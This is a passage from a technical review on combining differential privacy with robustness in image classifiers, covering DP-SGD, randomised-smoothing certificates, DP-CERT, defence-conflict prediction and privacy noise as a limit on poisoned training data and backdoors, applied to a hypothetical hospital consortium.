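For a limit of r on each input value, Xu and Chen prove that the loss under attack is at most the bound for clean images plus a term of the order of

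r · k · (TC/h + √(Tk) · σₙ/h + √k · σ₀),

where k is the number of values in a patch, T the number of training steps, h the number of filters per class, σₙ the standard deviation of the noise in each step and σ₀ that of the starting weights. The middle part comes from privacy noise. It grows with √T because random steps partly cancel. If the trainer wants to keep ε fixed while running more steps, σₙ also has to grow with √T, and the noise part then grows in proportion to T.

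The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and a higher limit does not prove that the loss itself is higher. The result therefore explains how DP-SGD can harm robustness but does not show that it must. The proof also assumes large batches and noise that is small compared with the features. In an experiment on 450 artificial examples, the loss under attack rose with the noise for some classes and groups but not for all.

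### When private training is no less robust

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion, arguing that earlier researchers had chosen unsuitable clipping bounds and step sizes. Neither setting affects ε, so the trainer can tune both for robustness without changing each run's formal privacy guarantee.

The main experiment used a network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Its features were kept fixed, and only the final linear layer was trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack.

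| Training of the final layer | Clean images | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for clean accuracy | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% |
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for robustness | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% |
| Ordinary, tuned for clean accuracy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% |
| Private (ε = 2), adversarial training | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% |
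| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% |

Two models with the same ε, whose clean accuracies differed by only three points, had robust accuracies of 68.85% and 0.16%. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would have favoured the second. In a related test that scaled every gradient to the same length, increasing the step size from 1/64 to 1/2 raised clean accuracy from 89.45% to 92.70% but reduced robust accuracy at r = 2/255 from 81.03% to 26.97%. This fits the pattern on MNIST, where a larger C with an unchanged step size made the network easier to fool. But large steps also harmed robustness without any privacy noise, so noise cannot be the only cause.

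The private model's lead over ordinary training is less impressive than it looks. The lead was about one point at r = 2/255, the attack size Bu and Zhang used for tuning, and reached 15 points only at r = 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training beat both models by a wide margin. All the attacks in their comparison of methods used gradients, so a boundary attack would have been a useful check.

Bu and Zhang support their case with a theorem about a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other, in which training adjusts only a single offset. Clipping limits every example's pull on this offset to the same maximum, so the offset can settle at the value it would have in a classifier built to resist attacks, rather than the value that gives the highest clean accuracy. The theorem matches the experiment, which trains only a linear layer, but does not cover training a whole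 deep network.

Training all layers largely removed the advantage. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, without a careful search for robust settings. At r = 2/255, accuracy was 1.3% with ε = 2 and 1.2% without privacy, so neither model was usable under attack. When the attack was instead limited by the total length of the change to the image, the private model kept 47.0% accuracy and the ordinary one 66.9%. This 20-point gap exceeds the 12-point gap on clean images.

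The contrary result therefore depends on tuning and on good features learned without the private data. The hospitals start from random parameters and train every layer, so their case is closer to the MNIST studies. However, Bu and Zhang did train a small CIFAR-10 network without pre-training, and no ordinary model they plotted beat it on both clean and robust accuracy. Pre-training on photographs may also help little with X-rays. In one of Xu and Chen's experiments, the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 91% to 37% when they rotated the fine-tuning and test images by 67.5 degrees but left the pre-training images upright.

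Whatever network they choose, the hospitals should select C and the step size by measuring accuracy both under attack and on clean images. They should tune these values on public X-ray collections, because every trial on patients' records adds to the total privacy loss.

### Predicting whether two defences conflict

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a quick check called Def\Con. The check consists of up to four questions about two existing defences, considered in the order the trainer applies them.

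1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, predict a conflict, because it may overwrite the earlier one. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing at all, predict none.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark based on a backdoor does? If not, predict no conflict.
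4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, predict a conflict, and otherwise none.

Suppose the hospitals watermark their model by planting a harmless backdoor in the training images, so that they can later prove ownership if the model is stolen. They then train with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of unusual records and so tends to erase backdoors. Def\Con predicts a conflict because the two defences act at different stages and DP-SGD weakens the backdoor that the watermark depends on. Earlier experiments had found such a conflict. Limiting the influence of unusual records can also help against an attacker's backdoor, and some theorems use privacy noise to bound the effect of poisoning.

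Def\Con correctly predicted whether two defences would conflict for seven of the eight pairs that other researchers had already tested. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90%. A simpler rule, which accepts any two defences that act at different stages, scored 40%. Duddu and colleagues had refined their method on earlier published work, so their own experiments on 30 previously untested pairs are better evidence. In those experiments, Def\Con scored 86% and the simpler rule scored 36%.

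These scores come from two image datasets, one of clothing and one of faces. The method also does not account for the combined model's accuracy, so two defences can count as compatible even if the resulting classifier is too inaccurate to use. The four questions cover whether a later defence disables an earlier one, but they do not cover the side effect that Song and colleagues measured, where the earlier defence increases the risk that the later one must control.

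Def\Con always predicts a conflict between adversarial training and DP-SGD, because both act during training and change the whole model. Duddu and colleagues left this pair out of their new tests, along with nine others in which both defences act during training. They expect a conflict because a network tends to forget the first defence while it learns the second. This applies if the hospitals train adversarially and then continue with DP-SGD, but not if they do both in the same step. In Bu and Zhang's experiment, private adversarial training of the final layer reached 75.56% at r = 4/255, so the two can work together in at least one setting. A procedure that combines them has to create altered copies of each X-ray, compute a separate gradient for each record and count all its copies towards the same patient's privacy loss. Cresswell warns that this greatly increases the time and memory needed.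 Methods that try to repair the conflict have to deal with that increase as well.

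## Training one central model that is both private and robust

Suppose the hospitals give their records to one trusted trainer, who wants a classifier with both differential privacy and certified robustness to altered inputs. *Augment then Smooth*, by Wu and colleagues, proposes DP-CERT, which combines DP-SGD for the privacy guarantee with randomised smoothing for the robustness certificate.

### Certificates from noisy votes

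In randomised smoothing, the user adds fresh Gaussian noise to an image x many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. Let σₓ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, as distinct from σ, the noise level in DP-SGD. If the network gives the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the vote stays the same for every change to x that is shorter than

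r = (σₓ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σₓ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small. The attacker gains most if the network's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. In that case, a shift of length t reduces the leading label's share of the vote from 90% to Φ(1.28 − t/0.5). The share is 75% at t = 0.3 and 50% at t = 0.64, where the label loses its majority. Because this is the worst case, the certificate holds for any network and any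 method of attack.

The user must estimate the probabilities by sampling. Wu and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the leading label and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% risk that the bound is wrong. Certifying one X-ray therefore takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 at σₓ = 0.5.

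A radius of 0.64 gives less protection on a large image when the change is spread over every pixel. A change of that length, spread evenly, alters each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3/255. On a grey X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels, it alters each pixel by only 0.3/255. Changing every pixel of the X-ray by 8/255 produces a change of length 16, far beyond the certified radius. The certificate is more useful against changes to a few pixels, such as one that alters 100 pixels by less than 16/255 each.

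As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The network therefore has to be accurate on noisy images. At σₓ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, so the network's input is almost never close to the original. Training on noisy copies makes the network more accurate on such inputs, but those copies create a privacy problem.

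### Why altered copies threaten privacy

DP-SGD can hide a record because clipping limits how far one gradient can move the sum to at most C. If the trainer adds two noisy copies of each patient's X-ray and clips all three gradients separately, one patient can move the sum by up to 3C, and the trainer needs three times as much noise to keep the same ε. Adversarial copies pose the same problem because the attack generates them from the private image.

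DP-SGD can make a network more vulnerable to evasion attacks, and a strict privacy limit may add to this vulnerability by forcing the trainer to stop before the network has finished learning.

### DP-CERT step by step

For the hospitals' 500,000 X-rays, DP-CERT would run as follows.

1. Draw a batch by including each X-ray independently with probability q = 1%.
2. Make K altered copies of each X-ray in the batch, either by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₓ or by running an attack. Keep the original too.
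3. Compute the gradients for the original and its copies, and average these K + 1 gradients.
4. Clip the average to length C.
5. Add up the clipped averages of all X-rays in the batch, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, divide by the batch size and update the model.
6. After training, answer each query by a vote over noisy copies, using the same σₓ.

Averaging the gradients before clipping avoids extra privacy loss. Suppose C = 1 and an X-ray and its two copies have the gradients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which clipping shortens to (0.71, 0.71), a vector of length 1. Clipping the three gradients separately and then adding them would give (1.71, 1.71), which has length 2.41. With averaging, a patient's X-ray contributes one vector of length at most C, however many copies there are, so the same noise gives the same ε as training without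 copies. De and colleagues introduced this technique in 2022, under the name augmentation multiplicity, to make private models more accurate.

The argument covers noisy copies, adversarial copies and extra penalty terms, as long as step 3 uses only one record and the current model. It would fail if the trainer blended two patients' images or used batch normalisation, because removing one patient would then change another patient's gradient. The vote in step 6 causes no additional privacy loss because it uses only the finished model.

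The hospitals could use the same technique to protect patients who have several X-rays. In step 1, the trainer would draw patients instead of images, then average the gradients over all of a patient's images and their copies before clipping. A patient with four X-rays would then be protected at the stated ε instead of at four times that value.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since adding two copies of each image triples the number of gradients. However, Wu and colleagues needed only two copies per image on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), and one on CIFAR-10. Using eight brought little further gain.

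### Four ways to make the copies useful

DP-Gaussian, the simplest variant, trains on noisy copies without an added penalty. DP-Stability adds a penalty when the network's output probabilities for a noisy copy differ from those for the original. DP-MACER tries to increase the certified radius directly. This radius depends on the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), so DP-MACER adds a penalty when a correctly classified image has a gap below a target.

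DP-SmoothAdv uses adversarial copies. To make each copy, it searches near the original for an image that minimises the correct label's average probability over several noisy versions of that image. This search makes DP-SmoothAdv the slowest variant.

Wu and colleagues trained all the private models with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned CrossViT-Tiny, a small network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy on clean images and its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a radius of at least 0.25.

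| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy (σₓ = 0.25) | Certified, σₓ = 0.25 | Certified, σₓ = 0.5 | Certified, σₓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| DP-Gaussian | 87.6% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 25.4% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 87.9% | 44.3% | 31.9% | 21.0% |
| DP-Stability | 88.5% | 41.6% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| DP-MACER | 87.5% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

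A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10%, so smoothing is useless here without noisy training. DP-CERT helps a great deal, though its clean accuracy is one or two points lower than DP-SGD's. The clean figures describe the network's answer to a single unaltered image, but the certificates apply only to the vote, so the hospitals could not claim both 87.6% accuracy and a certificate for the same prediction.

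The results on the other two datasets are more relevant to the hospitals, because Wu and colleagues trained those networks from random parameters. With σₓ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, DP-SGD had a certified accuracy of 50.0% on digits and 29.8% on clothing. DP-Gaussian reached 94.7% and 73.0%, but its clean accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower than DP-SGD's on digits and 3.5 lower on clothing. The other three variants had almost the same certified accuracy as DP-Gaussian.

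Wu and colleagues therefore recommend DP-Gaussian for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning, where it had the best clean accuracy of the four methods. They advise against DP-SmoothAdv because of the computation it requires. It led on CIFAR-10 at σₓ = 0.25 but fell behind at both higher noise levels, so their advice seems sound.

They also investigated why DP-SGD alone does so badly. For each test image, they measured the local Lipschitz constant, which is how much the network's internal features could change per unit of change in the input. Images with a high constant tended to have small certified radii. DP-SGD also left some images with very steep loss gradients, probably because clipping limits the influence of difficult examples, so the network never learns them properly. DP-CERT left fewer such images. On MNIST at σₓ = 0.5, most certified radii under DP-Gaussian were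 above 1.0, with a peak at 1.6, the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 votes.

The hospitals should choose σₓ by the certified accuracy at a radius that matters to them. Researchers often report the average certified radius instead, but *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this measure. In the DP-CERT results for DP-Gaussian on CIFAR-10, raising σₓ from 0.25 to 1 increased the average radius from 0.246 to 0.299, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 fell from 41.8% to 25.4%. The average rose because larger radii on easy images outweighed the loss of certificates on harder ones.

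The privacy setting is also weaker than the hospitals would want. With ε = 3, an attacker's confidence that a particular record was in the training data could rise from 50% to 95%. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a δ of 10⁻⁵ allows an average of 0.5 records to be exposed in the worst case.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on pre-training as well. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a best result of 56.4% for DP-SGD without pre-training at ε = 1, though the stricter ε accounts for part of the difference. The paper's own method reaches 82.96%, but it protects the images and not their labels, so it would not suit the hospitals, whose labels are diagnoses.

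### What earlier methods cost

SecureSGD (2019) was the first method designed to provide both privacy and robustness guarantees. It adds different amounts of noise to different elements of the gradient for privacy, and uses PixelDP, an older form of smoothing, to certify robustness.

PixelDP applies the inequality of differential privacy to a single test image, treating its pixels as records. Noise in the input or a hidden layer ensures that a change of length 1 to the image alters the average score of any label by a factor of at most e^κ, apart from a small failure term. The leading score might fall by that factor while the runner-up's rises by it, so the prediction is safe if the leading score is more than e^(2κ) times the runner-up's. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet this condition for κ up to about 1.10, while scores of 0.7 and 0.3 meet it only up to about 0.42.

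PixelDP's guarantee covers the pixels of the image being classified, not the training data, so a model can satisfy it and still reveal which patients it was trained on. This is why SecureSGD needs gradient noise.

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) introduces StoBatch. The trainer adds noise to the training images before training starts, and more in a hidden layer. An auto-encoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, extracts features from the noisy images, and a second network classifies them. The trainer creates adversarial examples from the noisy images and the model's predicted labels, so the attack never uses the originals. Each record stays in one fixed batch and, according to the paper's analysis, the privacy loss does not accumulate over the training steps. The noise in the images and the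 hidden layer also contributes to the robustness certificate.

The scale of StoBatch's noise is proportional to the number of input values multiplied by roughly the number of hidden neurons, and inversely proportional to the batch size. A 512 × 512 X-ray has 334 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so with the same hidden layer and privacy parameter, the trainer would need 334 times as much noise or batches 334 times as large.

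TransDenoiser (2022) starts from a pre-trained classifier and adds noise to the gradients with respect to the input during training. It uses a noise distribution that reportedly gives the same privacy with less noise. A separate diffusion model removes noise from the images before classification, which makes each prediction slower.

On CIFAR-10, every variant of DP-CERT had a higher certified accuracy than these three methods at the same ε. Wu and colleagues put the gain over the best earlier method at up to 2.5 times. But in their discussion, they call the best variant over 250% better than TransDenoiser at a radius of 0.7, which would literally mean more than 3.5 times.

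The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with that of the network. Wu and colleagues could not run the earlier methods, so they copied the published results. TransDenoiser used the older VGG16 network, while DP-CERT used CrossViT-Tiny, a much smaller network with a newer design. The exact size of DP-CERT's advantage is therefore less well supported than the claim that it is simpler.

### Adversarial training without a certificate

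Bu, Li and Zhao proposed a more direct combination in 2022. Before each DP-SGD step, the trainer replaces every image in the batch with one adversarial version, made with PGD or a single-step attack. Each record still contributes one clipped gradient, so ε does not change. The attack adds computation, but the trainer does not compute gradients for several copies of each image. Prediction needs only one run of the network.

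The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Private adversarial training did well when Bu and Zhang trained only a final layer on fixed, pre-trained features, which the hospitals lack. But Duddu and colleagues cite work by Hayes and others (2022), who found that combining privacy and robustness made models generalise worse.

Accuracy under attack is not directly comparable with certified accuracy. At ε = 2, Bu and Zhang reached 72% on CIFAR-10 against attacks of length 0.5, while DP-Gaussian certified only 41.8% at length 0.25 with ε = 3. These results come from different networks and also measure different things. A stronger attack might lower the 72%, whereas the certified figure is a lower limit calculated for the worst possible decision boundary. The hospitals could use adversarial training if they mainly want resistance to known attacks, and smoothing if they need a proof and have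 enough computing power for the votes.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise at prediction time, but uses them for a joint certificate that covers tampered training data as well as altered inputs.

### Does the stated ε hold?

DP-CERT relies on the standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD. Wang, Cui and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that this accounting covers the noisy sum of clipped gradients, but most trainers then divide that sum by a batch size. Dividing by a fixed number does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because no later computation on a private result can. But if removing one record changes the divisor, the division itself depends on private data.

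DP-CERT's pseudocode divides the noisy sum of gradients by the number of records actually drawn for the batch. This can make one patient's influence larger than the bound used in the privacy accounting. Suppose a batch contains b other X-rays whose clipped gradients all have length C and point in the same direction, and the patient's gradient has length C and points in the opposite direction. Adding the patient moves the sum by C, which matches the bound. But the average moves by 2C/(b + 1), because the new record also dilutes the others, while the noise on the average is σC/(b + 1). The shift is therefore 2/σ times the noise instead of 1/σ.

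In this extreme case, the model gets about as much privacy as the trainer would expect from half the noise. Real gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, so the shift would usually be closer to the expected one, but differential privacy has to hold even in the worst case.

The size of the noise can also reveal whether a record was in the batch. With one more record, the trainer divides by b + 1 instead of b, so the noise in every coordinate is slightly weaker. At b = 5,000 the difference is 0.02%. An observer who knew the rest of the batch could estimate the noise level from all d coordinates, with an error of about 0.07% for a million parameters and 0.014% for 25 million. Because this error shrinks as d grows, the guarantees that Wang and colleagues derive are weaker for larger networks.

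This second effect probably weakens the proof more than it exposes the hospitals' patients. The proof assumes that the observer knows which other records are in the batch, but in practice random sampling makes the batch size vary by about 70 from step to step, which would hide one extra X-ray. The doubled shift is the more serious flaw because it does not depend on the observer knowing the batch size.

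Wang and colleagues also audited four DP-SGD implementations, and all of them leaked more than the standard accounting allowed. The tests were designed to expose the problem, using datasets of only a few records, a single training step and a high noise level of σ = 10. For the method that divides by the realised batch size, each record had at least a 50% chance of being drawn, compared with 1% for the hospitals. When Wang and colleagues calculated a limit on that method's one-step guarantee for 60,000 records, the result was close to the claimed guarantee. They have no such figure for many steps, and they acknowledge that a flawed one-step proof leaves the total ε unjustified but does not show that the actual leakage exceeds it.

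Anyone who follows DP-CERT's pseudocode literally and reports ε = 3 is therefore claiming more than the standard proof supports. The published experiments probably didn't follow it literally, because they used version 1.3.0 of Opacus, Meta's library for private training. According to Wang and colleagues' table of versions, that version divides by the expected batch size, qN, rounded down.

Rounding qN down to get the divisor can also break the standard guarantee. With N = 50,000 and q = 1%, the divisor is 500, but removing one record makes it 499. The guarantee holds if removing a record leaves the rounded value unchanged. An earlier audit of Opacus measured a leakage of about 2.5 on small datasets where the software reported an ε of about 1.2, but found no such gap on large datasets.

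The hospitals can avoid the problem by fixing q = 1% and a divisor of 5,000 before training, and keeping them even if the number of records changes slightly. Opacus 1.5.4 also has a setting that leaves the sum undivided, so the trainer can include the divisor in the step size instead.

Shuffling the data while reporting an ε calculated for independent sampling is a separate error, which fixing the divisor does not correct. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) showed that, at low noise levels, shuffling can leak considerably more than that ε allows.

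### How far private training has scaled

Independent sampling is awkward at large scale because batch sizes vary, while fast software is often built for a fixed size. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reported no known earlier use of independent sampling with DP-SGD on massive datasets. One solution, described in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), is to draw each batch independently and then pad it to a fixed size with dummy records that contribute nothing to the gradient.

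Private training has nevertheless been used for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report that Google calls it "the world's most capable differentially private LLM". Its privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection.

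VaultGemma's guarantee covers only privacy. Researchers developed and tested SecureSGD, StoBatch, TransDenoiser and DP-CERT on image classification benchmarks such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so their results don't show that a private language model can also be certifiably robust. Applying DP-CERT to a language model would at least double the number of gradients, and 10,000 votes per answer would take a great deal of computation. Gaussian noise also can't be added directly to words. A trainer could add it to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but a small radius there might not cover an attack that replaces one word with another.

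## Using privacy noise to limit poisoned training data

DP-CERT certifies predictions against altered inputs, but its certificate does not cover poisoned training data. It still limits poisoning because it trains with DP-SGD, which bounds how much one record can change the distribution of trained models. If that bound is tight, a few poisoned records cannot change the distribution much either.

### From one record to several

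Suppose the hospitals use a training algorithm that satisfies pure ε-DP, meaning that δ = 0. They run it many times on the same data, with fresh noise each time, and let the resulting models vote on a patient's X-ray. 90% of the models answer "diseased" and 10% answer "healthy". One added record can raise the probability of "healthy" by a factor of at most e^ε, and k added records by at most e^(kε). The attacker needs to raise it to 50%, so the vote is safe as long as

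0.1 · e^(kε) < 0.5, or kε < ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

The certificate covers up to three poisoned records at ε = 0.5 and none at ε = 2. The certificate holds for every kind of poisoning, including backdoors and clean-label attacks, because the differential privacy guarantee does not depend on what the added records contain. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, so ε = 0.5 covers only one altered record.

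The hospitals can only measure the votes of models trained on data that may already contain poison. Because the inequality holds in both directions, they can use these votes to bound how models trained on the clean data would have voted. If 90% of the measured models answer "diseased" and the attacker added no more than three records, most models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

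Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved an early and more general version of this result in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). Their attacker tries to minimise the expected value of a chosen objective, such as the model's loss on certain images with the labels the attacker wants. If the objective is non-negative, poisoning k records can reduce its expected value by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the attacker needs to poison at least seven records to halve that value and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

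The guarantee is weaker for DP-SGD, which has a δ above zero. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a cost that starts at its maximum, the theorem no longer rules out complete success once the attacker controls 93 records. In experiments on simpler private learners, Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theory allows. The true protection may be stronger than the theorem guarantees, or better attacks may exist.

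These limits are far too low for the hospitals. They would need an ε of about 0.006 to certify a 90% vote against 250 added images, and about 0.00003 against 50,000. Training with that much noise could not produce a useful network, so the certificate can cover a few bad records but not a corrupted hospital.

### A tighter certificate for backdoors

A single pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm only roughly, because the same algorithm satisfies many such pairs. Its privacy profile is the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the whole profile to obtain a tighter certificate. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and δ(ε) the profile for k changed records. The prediction is safe if

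max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the smallest share the attack could leave the leading label, and 1 minus the second term is the largest share the runner-up could reach. The condition therefore requires the leading label to stay ahead even in the worst case. Here ε can also be negative. For pure ε-DP and a vote of 90% to 10%, the condition reduces to kε < ln 5.

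The trainer computes the privacy profile of one DP-SGD step and combines it numerically over all steps. Calculating separately for each mix of added and removed records gives a tighter result than calculating once for the worst mix. The trainer can then add the profile of Gaussian noise on the test image, as in randomised smoothing, to get a joint certificate against backdoors.

The experiments used DP-SGD to train a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ = 3, C = 1 and an average batch of 128. At these settings, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, which gives a rough estimate of what the method can certify. Eight epochs on CIFAR-10 take about T = 3,125 steps, over which each poisoned record shifts the outcome by q√T/σ, or 0.0477 standard deviations. A vote of 90% tolerates a total shift of 1.28 standard deviations, so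 the certificate covers about 26 poisoned records.

A change of length r to the test image adds a shift of r/σₓ, where σₓ is the noise on each pixel value. The two shifts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√((0.0477k)² + (r/σₓ)²) < 1.28.

With σₓ = 0.5 and no poisoned records, the radius is 0.64, the same as for randomised smoothing alone. With 20 poisoned records, it falls to 0.43.

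The paper presents its results as graphs of certified accuracy against the number of changed records. On both datasets, it compares the method with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data, and with an earlier analysis of DP-SGD. It reports better certificates than that earlier analysis, which did not account for the fact that k records can shift a sum of clipped gradients by kC instead of C. Longer training weakened the certificates, which is consistent with the √T in the estimate.

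The joint certificate does not cover most visible triggers, since turning a single black pixel white already changes an image by a length of 1. But the hospitals can apply the poisoning certificate directly to an X-ray that contains the trigger. If the vote on that image is safe against k poisoned records, clean training data would have led to the same answer, so a white square in the corner would be no more harmful than it is to a cleanly trained classifier. The hospitals need the joint certificate only to guarantee that the answer matches the one for the unaltered X-ray.

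### The privacy cost of the vote

DP-SGD certificates depend on how a label's probability varies across training runs, so the hospitals have to train many models to estimate this. Each run uses the patients' records again and adds to the privacy loss. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* lists the extra computation as a limitation but does not count the extra privacy loss. The omission does not affect its robustness certificates, but the ε for the vote over all the models is larger than the ε for a single run.

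Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* that averaging the outputs of several models weakens the privacy guarantee, multiplying ε by the number of models. They used 1,000 models to measure certified accuracy. In one of their main settings, each model has ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029. Multiplying both by 1,000 gives a total ε of 630 and a total δ of 2.9, and a δ above 1 permits any disclosure. Tighter accounting would give a stronger guarantee, but a rough Gaussian estimate still gives an ε of about 70.

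The CIFAR-10 example has a much smaller ε per run. By the same Gaussian approximation, ε is about 0.15 for one run at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 7 for 1,000 runs together. The robustness certificate depends on the per-run ε, but a patient's privacy depends on the total, so a trainer who reports only the per-run ε would greatly overstate the protection for patients.

Releasing a single model keeps the privacy loss low but removes the certified vote. In the first example, with ε = 0.5 and three poisoned records, the probability that one model wrongly predicts "healthy" could rise from 10% to 45%.

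### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced, avoids training repeatedly on the same records. It uses a fixed rule to divide the records into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing a record changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. An attacker with 19 poisoned records can at worst make the result 51 to 49, so the prediction does not change, but an attacker with 20 could force a tie.

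A vote of 90 to 10 is safe against 39 poisoned records, compared with about 26 in the DP-SGD estimate. However, each of the 100 models sees only 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which makes such a clear majority harder to reach. Splitting the data into more parts reduces the share of the vote that each poisoned record can affect, but leaves less data for each model.

The hospitals should make each hospital's records one part, so that the five corrupted hospitals control only five of the 50 votes, however many records they falsify. A random division would spread the 50,000 poisoned records across every part. With one part per hospital, the corrupted hospitals cannot change the outcome of any vote won by at least 31 to 19. This certificate covers all the poisoning in the hospitals' threat model, which the DP-SGD certificates cannot do. However, each model learns from 10,000 X-rays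 instead of 500,000. With only 20 examples of the rare form of the disease at each hospital, most of the models might fail to recognise it, and the certified result would then be wrong.

Partitioning alone provides no differential privacy, but the trainer can use DP-SGD on each part. Because each record affects only one model, the total ε is the largest ε of any part, not the sum. Xie and colleagues use this rule, called parallel composition, in their analysis of federated averaging. The rule would not fully cover a patient with X-rays at two hospitals, because that patient's privacy losses would add up. Private training is also harder on small parts, because at the same batch size each record appears in 50 times as many of the batches.

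### What privacy noise does to backdoors in practice

Certificates describe the worst case, so privacy noise may stop real attacks that no certificate covers. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tests this with item-level local DP, where each client runs DP-SGD on its own records, and user-level central DP, where a trusted server adds the noise. It compares both with clipping alone and with "weak DP", which adds too little noise for a meaningful ε.

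One test used 2,400 clients, each holding 100 handwritten digits. The server selected 24 clients per round for 300 rounds, always including one attacker. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labelled them all "0". The table gives accuracy on normal digits and the share of digits with the white pixel for which the backdoor worked.

| Defence | Normal accuracy | Backdoor success |
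|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping to length 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Clipping to length 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Weak DP | about 90% | 16% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 62% or 69% | 10% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

The paper gives both accuracy figures for local DP at ε = 3. Even central DP at ε = 3 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, although the introduction describes the loss as limited. The table only partly supports Naseri and colleagues' conclusion that DP stops backdoors better than clipping or weak DP, because clipping to length 3 was almost as effective as the best private setting and hardly reduced accuracy. Noise seems to have helped more on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor made the model label red cars as cats. Clipping reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, and central DP at ε = 2.8 reduced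 it to 8%, with a normal accuracy of 78%.

In another test, closer to the hospitals' situation, ten of the 100 clients were attackers and every client took part in every round. On handwritten digits, central DP at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%, while normal accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success fell from 58% to 30%. These reductions are useful, but a corrupted hospital would still have a good chance of hiding a patient's disease.

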